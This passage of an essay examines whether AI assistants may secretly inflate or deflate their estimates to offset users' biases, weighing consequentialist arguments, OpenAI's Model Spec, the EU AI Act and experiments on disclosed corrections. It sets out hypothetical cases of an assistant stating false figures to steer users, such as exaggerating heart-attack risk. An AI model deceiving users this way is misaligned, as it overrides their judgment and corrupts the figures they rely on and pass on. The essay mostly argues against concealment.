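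Consent in advance is a better answer. If the organiser says beforehand that she always underestimates crowds and wants the assistant to push her figures up, she has identified the bias herself, and the correction is no longer paternalistic. It can even involve a false statement without wronging her, just as poker players don't wrong each other by bluffing. But the consent has to be reasonably specific. Accepting terms of service that mention adjustments deep in the text doesn't count for much. Lemken suggests making people choose actively, with no option preselected, which can reduce both the loss of autonomy and the harm to people whom a default doesn't suit. A developer could apply this to corrections by asking users whether they want them.

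The organiser should also be able to refuse easily at the moment of the correction, when she may know something she didn't know when she agreed to it. If the advice is shaded, she should be able to ask for the plain estimate and get it. This protects only people who suspect a correction, so it can't replace disclosure.

### The best case for concealment

Concealment is easiest to defend when a lot is at stake and the false belief is small. Suppose a man with chest pain thinks there is a 2% chance he is having a heart attack, and would go to hospital if he thought it was 10%. The assistant estimates the chance at 20%. If it tells him this and he moves 40% of the way from his estimate to the one he hears, he ends up at about 9% and stays at home. If it says 40% instead, the same adjustment takes him to about 17%, and he goes. At a 20% chance, about 200 out of a thousand people in his position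 would be having a heart attack.

A follower of Sidgwick would say that the harm of giving a false percentage is trivial compared with the lives it could save. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defended Sidgwick's view of secrecy in 2010, so it still has supporters. The man who is told the false percentage might well agree. If asked a year earlier whether he would want an assistant to exaggerate in these circumstances, he might have said yes, and he would probably be grateful afterwards.

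The weak point in the case for concealment is the comparison with a bare "20%". An assistant can also say that one chance in five is far too high to ignore, that people with heart attacks often talk themselves out of getting help, and that the man should call an ambulance now. Only the benefit that concealment adds over this open advice counts in its favour. If announced corrections backed by evidence keep about four fifths of their effect, as the best estimate from the conspiracy experiments suggests, that benefit is much smaller than it first appears.

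The developer has to weigh this benefit against what happens if users find out. Suppose, for illustration, that shaded figures lead 1,000 people a year to go to hospital who would otherwise have stayed at home, and that open advice would lead 800 to go. Concealment then gains 200 visits a year. If users discover it, they may trust the assistant less even when it is open, so that only 500 a year follow its advice, 300 fewer than if it had always been open. If the secret lasts two years and trust takes another two to recover, concealment gains 400 visits and loses 600. If the secret lasted ten years, concealment would gain far more visits than it lost. The result therefore depends on how long the secret would last and how far trust would fall.

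It probably wouldn't last long, because the shading formula depends on the user's first guess. Suppose the fair organiser has a deputy who expects 250 visitors. With the same weights, the best combination of the deputy's guess and the assistant's 200 is 210, and to bring the deputy to 210 the assistant has to say 150. So two colleagues who asked the same assistant about the same fair would hear 300 and 150, and they would notice the discrepancy if they compared answers.

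How far trust would fall is less clear, because nobody seems to have tested how users react when they discover that an assistant has been skewing its estimates for their benefit. The experiments on defaults revealed afterwards and on conflicts of interest suggest that trust would fall somewhat. People might forgive an exaggeration that got them to hospital. But an assistant that gives many kinds of advice has more to lose than an adviser people consult once, because its users would start to wonder whether its other figures were skewed too.

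Some people would object to concealment even if nobody discovered it. The man with chest pain can't object to an adjustment he doesn't know about, or point out that the assistant has misjudged how he treats advice. If he takes its figures at face value, he will believe he has a 40% chance of a heart attack, and he may repeat that number to a paramedic.

### What OpenAI's rules allow

The 2025 version of the Model Spec forbids most hidden corrections. By default, the assistant may not deliberately make untrue statements or withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth. Saying 300 while believing 200 breaks the first part of this rule, and not mentioning the adjustment breaks the second. The Spec also forbids white lies. In one example, a user who has cheated on his girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive him, and the assistant may not say it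 is sure she will just to ease his anxiety.

OpenAI's rule against sycophancy also covers shading, although the company probably didn't have shading in mind. On objective questions, the facts in an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question, and an assistant that tells one colleague 300 and the other 150 because of their first guesses clearly violates this. The assistant may explain that a theory has no evidence to support it, but it should not try to persuade the user unless asked. If a user writes that taxes are bad and invites the assistant to change their mind, it should argue the opposing case. The chatbot that Costello and colleagues instructed only to provide accurate information would probably comply with these rules.

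The rule about hidden goals could allow a company to consent to a hidden correction on its users' behalf. Unless explicitly instructed, the assistant must never lie or covertly pursue goals "without disclosure and consent at the relevant authority level". That level can be OpenAI, the user or the developer, meaning a company that builds a product on the model. OpenAI's own examples include a company that tells the assistant to deflect questions about which model it runs on, and another that tells it to argue against affirmative action. In the second example, OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. OpenAI does prohibit using its models for large-scale manipulation, and its usage policies forbid some kinds of deception. But under this rule alone, the fair organiser might never learn that a company had ordered the shading.

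OpenAI replaced this version on 29 October 2026 with one organised around five values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty and transparency now mean being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about, and human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear, and that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully follow the document.

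The new version also addresses paternalism. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage warning that a model which "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces that person's judgment with its own, "risking paternalism or worse". If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can mention that they might regret it and help them think it over. It should not treat its prediction of their eventual decision as a decision they have already made. This permits open corrections but rules out most hidden ones, because a hidden correction acts on such a prediction.

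Mowshowitz considers the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He describes it as a set of rules of action, in contrast to Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which emphasises character and virtue. Users can still explicitly override the rules that OpenAI places at user level. In the 2025 version, these included the rule against lying, so an organiser who wanted shaded estimates could ask for them.

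### What European law forbids

*Article 5* of the EU's AI Act prohibits AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if the technique causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the goal as protecting people's ability to make autonomous decisions.

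The harm condition makes the law much more permissive than OpenAI's rules. An assistant that says 300 to get the organiser to 180 is deliberately using a deceptive technique, and it changes what she does. But it leaves her with a better plan, so the ban almost certainly doesn't apply. The ban could apply to an assistant that exaggerated a medical risk and frightened people into needless surgery. Good intentions would not necessarily protect the developer, because the law covers techniques that distort behaviour whether or not that is their objective.

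Disclosure would not necessarily protect the developer either. The Act's recitals, which explain how to interpret its articles, extend the concern about manipulation to techniques that people know about but still cannot control or resist. A developer could therefore tell every user about a harmful correction and still break the law if knowing about it didn't help users resist it.

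## Forms of correction that an AI assistant can announce

An announced correction has to work on a user who knows about it, so it can't depend on the user believing something false. That rules out most shading but leaves an AI assistant several other ways to offset the user's bias.

### Stating the estimate and the adjustment separately

The assistant could tell the fair organiser, who guessed 100, "My estimate is 200. People in your position usually move about half as far as they should, so I would settle on 180." She sees the unadjusted estimate, the bias and a recommended figure that already allows for her guess.

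The assistant has not inflated any figures, so she has no inflation to undo. But she could misread the 180. If she takes it as the assistant's own estimate and moves her usual 40% of the way towards it, she plans for 132, which is worse than the 140 she would have reached if the assistant had simply told her 200. The assistant should therefore explain that 180 already combines her guess with its own.

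Vodrahalli and colleagues simulated a user who ignores advice unless the AI's confidence exceeds their own by 10 points, and calculated how much to exaggerate the AI's confidence for that user. An assistant could instead openly show users how likely they and the AI each are to be right. *Who Should I Trust* (2023) tested this with 289 people, who used five facts about a stranger, such as age and occupation, to predict whether the stranger earned more than $50,000. The AI was right in 70% of cases.

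Participants first judged 20 cases alone. The software turned their answers into a set of rules, which they could edit. For each new case, the software looked up ten similar people whose incomes were on record and worked out how often the participant's rules would have given the right answer for them, giving closer matches more weight. Three groups then got help based on this estimate.

| What participants saw | Final accuracy |
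|---|---|
| No AI | 72.1% |
| The AI's answer and confidence | 72.0% |
| The AI's answer, and gauges comparing its chance of being right with theirs | 75.8% |
| The AI's answer, but only after their own if they were likelier to be right | 76.7% |
| The AI's reasons, but not its answer if they were likelier to be right | 75.4% |

The gauges raised accuracy by 3.8 points over the AI's confidence alone, a difference that could be due to chance. The two designs that used the estimate without displaying it produced similar gains. This comparison does not show what share of the effect was retained after disclosure, because the designs differed in other ways and the estimate was not secret, since all three groups rated it in an exit survey. Still, there is no sign that displaying the estimate did much harm.

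Some users did not accept what the gauges showed. Of the 59 people who saw them, 19 said they followed whichever reading was higher, 15 ignored the gauges, and 14 doubted that software could estimate their ability. One of them wrote that the AI "did not actually know about me".

An assistant can avoid that objection by describing a common mistake instead of the user's own. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) had 628 people choose exercises for fictional characters. One group read, for example, that many people would choose resistance training for Natalie, that the AI suggested pilates, and that pilates would do more for her flexibility. The "many people" choice came from a model of how an average person would answer.

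These participants became better at the task than people who read an ordinary explanation of the AI's choice, and their decisions with the AI's help were no less accurate. People seemed to learn less when the AI contrasted its suggestion with a randomly chosen exercise, though that difference was only marginally significant. So it may matter that the assistant names a mistake people really make. A user with a bias blind spot may assume that only other people make that mistake, but can still learn from the assistant's reason.

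### An AI that told people about their own bias

A limited search of computer science preprints found no experiment in which an AI told users that it had adjusted its own advice to offset their bias. The closest is in *Fair Machine Guidance to Enhance Fair Decision Making in Biased People* (Yang, Yamashita and colleagues, 2024), where an AI told people about their bias and how to correct it, but left the judgments to them.

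The researchers recruited 459 people on a Japanese crowdsourcing site to judge 100 profiles, each with a photograph. Some participants played landlords looking for high-income tenants, and others played loan officers looking for risky borrowers. The instructions asked them to select equal proportions of white and non-white tenants, or of men and women. The researchers measured unfairness as the gap between the two groups' rates of favourable judgments. The main experiment included 99 people whose gap was at least 3 percentage points.

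Fifty participants saw only figures on their own predictions, such as having predicted high incomes for 25.4% of white people and 12.2% of non-white people. The other 49 also received guidance. The AI inferred which facts each person relied on, worked out criteria that would treat the groups more equally, and showed the two side by side. It also showed each person five of their earlier judgments with fairer answers. Everyone completed five rounds of feedback, judging 20 profiles after each, and then judged 100 profiles in a final test.

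The gap shrank for many participants, with or without guidance, and some overcorrected. The guidance did not reduce the gap significantly more than the figures alone, but it did change how people corrected themselves. People with guidance changed more of the criteria they used and became less sure that their judgments were fair, while many of those who saw only the figures just adjusted how many people they picked from each group.

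Of the 49 people who received the guidance, 21 found the AI's criteria persuasive and accepted them, 11 rejected them, and 4 wanted to follow them but could not work out how. Among those who saw only figures, 14 of 50 objected to equalising the proportions. One argued that anyone who can afford the rent should get a favourable decision, whatever their race. The researchers had selected the profiles so that high incomes were equally common in both groups, so a perfectly accurate judge would have had no gap between them. The instructions did not explain this, and an assistant that did might meet less resistance.

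Nobody received a concealed version of the guidance, so the experiment can't show how much of the guidance's effect survived disclosure. The experiment also had no group without feedback. Because the researchers had selected people with large gaps on the first test, some of those gaps would probably have shrunk on the second test even without feedback. Participants could also earn a bonus for fairness, which gave them a motive that an assistant's users may lack.

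### Changing the procedure and leaving the figures alone

An assistant can also correct a bias by changing the steps a user follows. It might ask the organiser for her estimate before giving its own, show her how many people came to fairs in similar villages, or list the best evidence against her guess. Knowing why the assistant does this should not spoil the benefit, because she still has to think and the attendance figures are still true.

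However, the procedure has to suit the bias. Asking the organiser for her estimate first would help if she deferred to the assistant too readily, but she defers too little. In *Who Should I Trust*, people who had to answer first often stuck to their answer, and the software made them do so only when it judged them more likely to be right. The attendance figures seem a better choice for the organiser. The assistant should also say how it selected the fairs, since it could steer her just as well by picking the six busiest.

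Overconfidence is one reason people underuse advice. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) found that people who overestimated their own performance relied less on an AI system and did worse as a result. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) tested three open ways to make people's confidence more realistic, with 241 participants who predicted incomes without an AI's help:

- Some had to name facts that pointed to the opposite answer and say why they might be wrong.
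- Some could bet up to 10 coins on each answer.
- Some first did 20 extra cases with the right answers and a summary of their record, such as "you tend to be over-confident".

People who considered the opposite, got feedback or made bets were all more accurate than a control group. Considering the opposite and getting feedback also brought people's confidence closer to their accuracy, but betting had no clear effect on that gap. Considering the opposite was the most mentally demanding. The control group had the least realistic confidence but rated it as more appropriate than the feedback and consider-the-opposite groups rated theirs.

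In a further experiment, 57 of 117 people received the feedback before working with an AI. They neglected good advice less than the others but accepted bad advice about as often, and their final answers were more accurate. Some of that gain may have come from practice, because the feedback session showed them 20 right answers that the others never saw, and they were already more accurate before they saw the AI's advice.

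Asking people to reflect on their confidence without giving them any such information seems to do less. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), this reflection did not significantly improve people's ability to tell good AI advice from bad, but questions from the AI did.

An assistant can also give its reasons only to users who seem doubtful. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports that showing supporting explanations when users' trust was low reduced their neglect of good advice by 13–31%. Showing explanations every time increased that neglect in one task, perhaps because people also saw more misleading ones. An assistant could say that it is explaining itself because the user seems unconvinced, and saying so would not weaken good reasons. But if its recommendation is wrong, this policy gives supporting arguments to the people who were right to doubt it.

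Users may also fail to use the evidence well. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people who could question a language model about its answer were not detectably more accurate than the model alone, although they moved less towards its answer when it was wrong.

### Corrections that users switch on themselves

A self-nudge is a nudge people set up for themselves, such as balancing a letter on the door handle as a reminder to post it. In *Self-Nudging and the Citizen Choice Architect*, Reijula and Hertwig (2020) point out that policymakers usually know more about nudges than the people they nudge, and propose sharing that knowledge, including what causes a problem and how a nudge would help, so that people can redesign their own surroundings.

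An assistant could announce a correction based on a user's own record. For example, after three fairs, it could show an organiser that each of her guesses was about 40% too low and offer to remind her the next time she makes one. If she accepts, the correction serves a purpose she has chosen, so she has little reason to resist it.

Self-nudges that work through effort or memory should remain effective when the person knows about them. A phone in the glove compartment is just as hard to reach for the driver who put it there. There is less evidence that this holds for techniques that work through attention. Reijula and Hertwig checked the 14 studies in a meta-analysis of food placement and found that none had told participants about the specific changes. Shading would still fail, because an organiser who set the adjustment herself could subtract it.

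A commitment device goes further than a reminder because it makes a later change of mind difficult or impossible. Reijula and Hertwig begin with Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas until the ship had passed the Sirens. The organiser might tell the assistant to hold the catering order until a day after she has looked at attendance at similar fairs. This protects her from a hasty decision but also makes the correction harder to refuse if she learns something new, such as the date of a rival fair. Letting her cancel the delay by typing a reason seems a fair compromise.

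The main weakness of this approach is that people may not use it. Reijula and Hertwig cite mixed results and relatively low adherence for voluntary self-control strategies such as joining Weight Watchers. People who do not believe they are biased will see no reason to switch on a correction, so the approach may miss many of those who need it most. Showing them their past errors before offering the correction could help.

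### Announced defaults and orderings

If the organiser asks for a draft catering order, the assistant has to include a number of visitors. It could enter 180 and add a note: "I've assumed 180 visitors, because similar fairs drew about 200 and you expect fewer. You can change it here." In most experiments, defaults kept most or all of their effect after disclosure, and this note also gives her a reason to keep the number.

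But a default can correct the order without correcting her judgment. She may leave 180 in the form while still expecting 140 people, and then hire too few stewards. The default also affects people whose original number was right, if they don't bother to change it.

For a user who relies too much on AI summaries, an assistant could also put customer reviews before its summary and say why. Wang and colleagues found that AI summaries influenced shoppers more when they came before customer reviews than after, while the reviews had a similar influence in either position. The experiment did not test announcing the order. The first source seemed to act as an anchor, and warnings removed about half of an anchor's effect in Wilson's largest experiment, so announcing the order might weaken its effect too.

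Suggested replies are another visible way to steer people. In *I followed what felt right, not what I was told*, Taheri, El Alaoui and colleagues (2026) studied how 160 people recognise prejudice against disabled people. Some participants chatted with a simulated disabled character while an AI coach privately suggested what to say. They often rejected prejudiced suggestions but used inclusive ones to keep the conversation respectful.

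This fits the idea that people go along with a disclosed influence when it helps them do what they already want. However, the evidence comes from participants' accounts, and few people would admit to following a prejudiced suggestion.

### Adding a prompt to reflect

In *Nudge plus*, Banerjee and John (2021) propose adding reflection to a nudge, either within it or close to it. In the catering form, the assistant could leave the 180 in place and ask, "Is anything about this year's fair different from past fairs?"

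The proposal draws on theories that distinguish fast, automatic thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. Some hold that slow thinking overrides fast thinking, and others that the two compete. Either account would give some reason to fear that a prompt to reflect would undo the nudge, as Bovens's conjecture implies. *Nudge plus* argues that a hybrid of the two accounts is more plausible, in which case a nudge and reflection could work together.

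The prompt is useful to an assistant because the organiser's answer may reveal a mistake in the correction. But it also invites her to look for reasons why this year is different, and she may go back down to 140 because of poor ones. A low share retained could mean that people dropped a good correction or a bad one after reflecting, so researchers should judge such a design by how close people's plans come to the actual outcome.

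Reflection also takes effort, as people who had to consider the opposite found, so it suits a catering order better than a question about which bus to take.

### Explaining every time or once

An assistant could explain its corrections each time it makes one, or once in its settings. A notice with each correction reaches users when they need it, but they may get used to it and stop reading (habituation). A notice in the settings causes less clutter, but users may forget it.

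A missed notice does little harm if the assistant hasn't altered its answer to offset a bias. An organiser who skips the sentence about people underusing advice still has the assistant's actual estimate of 200. If the correction is a step she can see, such as a question or a list of past fairs, it doesn't need its own notice, and a standing explanation of its purpose may be enough.

One round of feedback can have some lasting effect. In *Are You Really Sure?*, people received feedback only before they worked with the AI, but they still ignored its good advice less often over the next 20 cases. Yang and colleagues repeated their feedback five times. Neither experiment compared single with repeated feedback, and both took less than an hour on average, so they provide little evidence about months of daily use.

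An assistant could reasonably combine a standing explanation with a short notice whenever a correction changes its recommendation. For example, if the same marquee would hold either 140 or 180 visitors, the organiser does not need to read about her bias when she books it.

### Mistakes about the user

An assistant can correct a bias only if it has identified the bias correctly. In a test with 30 people, the software behind *Who Should I Trust* predicted about 81% of their decisions, but its estimates of their accuracy correlated only 0.48 with their actual accuracy. The researchers warn that if the software overestimated a doctor's ability, the doctor could become falsely confident in a diagnosis.

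Knowing what most people do is not enough either. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026) treats predicting an individual's choices and reproducing a population's biases as separate tests. A model could reproduce the population's biases and still be wrong about the organiser, who may be one of the few people who weigh advice correctly. Following the recommendation of 180 would do her no harm. But if she responds to the remark about underusing advice by adopting the assistant's 200 in full, she ends up 20 too high.

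The same correction can also affect people differently. In *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026), debiasing an article made readers more open to its perspective only if they scored low on cognitive flexibility. For highly flexible readers, the estimated effect was slightly negative, though that could be chance. The language models also overestimated how well their interventions worked, so developers should measure the benefit with users instead of relying on the assistant's estimate.

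A successful correction can leave users more exposed to the assistant's errors. In *Are You Really Sure?*, people who received feedback on their confidence more often followed whichever was more confident, themselves or the AI. This reduced errors when the AI's confidence was a reliable indicator of its accuracy, but increased them when the AI was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence.

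### Keeping a record of someone's biases

To tailor a correction, an assistant may have to store a history of the user's mistakes. Yang and colleagues' system needed 100 judgments from each person and produced a list of the facts that person relied on, which could include race or gender. An employer might want to see such a list, and an advertiser could use the organiser's record to exploit her habits.

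Some corrections need much less information. Buçinca and colleagues used a model that predicted an average person's answer, so it needed no information about the individual. They suggest that people might learn more from a model fitted to each of them, so this privacy could limit learning. An assistant could also ask the organiser for her guess, use it in that conversation and then delete it, or store only the bias she has reported herself.

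If the assistant keeps a record, users should be able to read, correct and delete it. Reading it would also be a form of disclosure, because users would learn what the assistant was trying to correct. An organiser who found the entry "underestimates crowds by 40%" could point out that two of the three fairs used to calculate that figure had unusually good weather.
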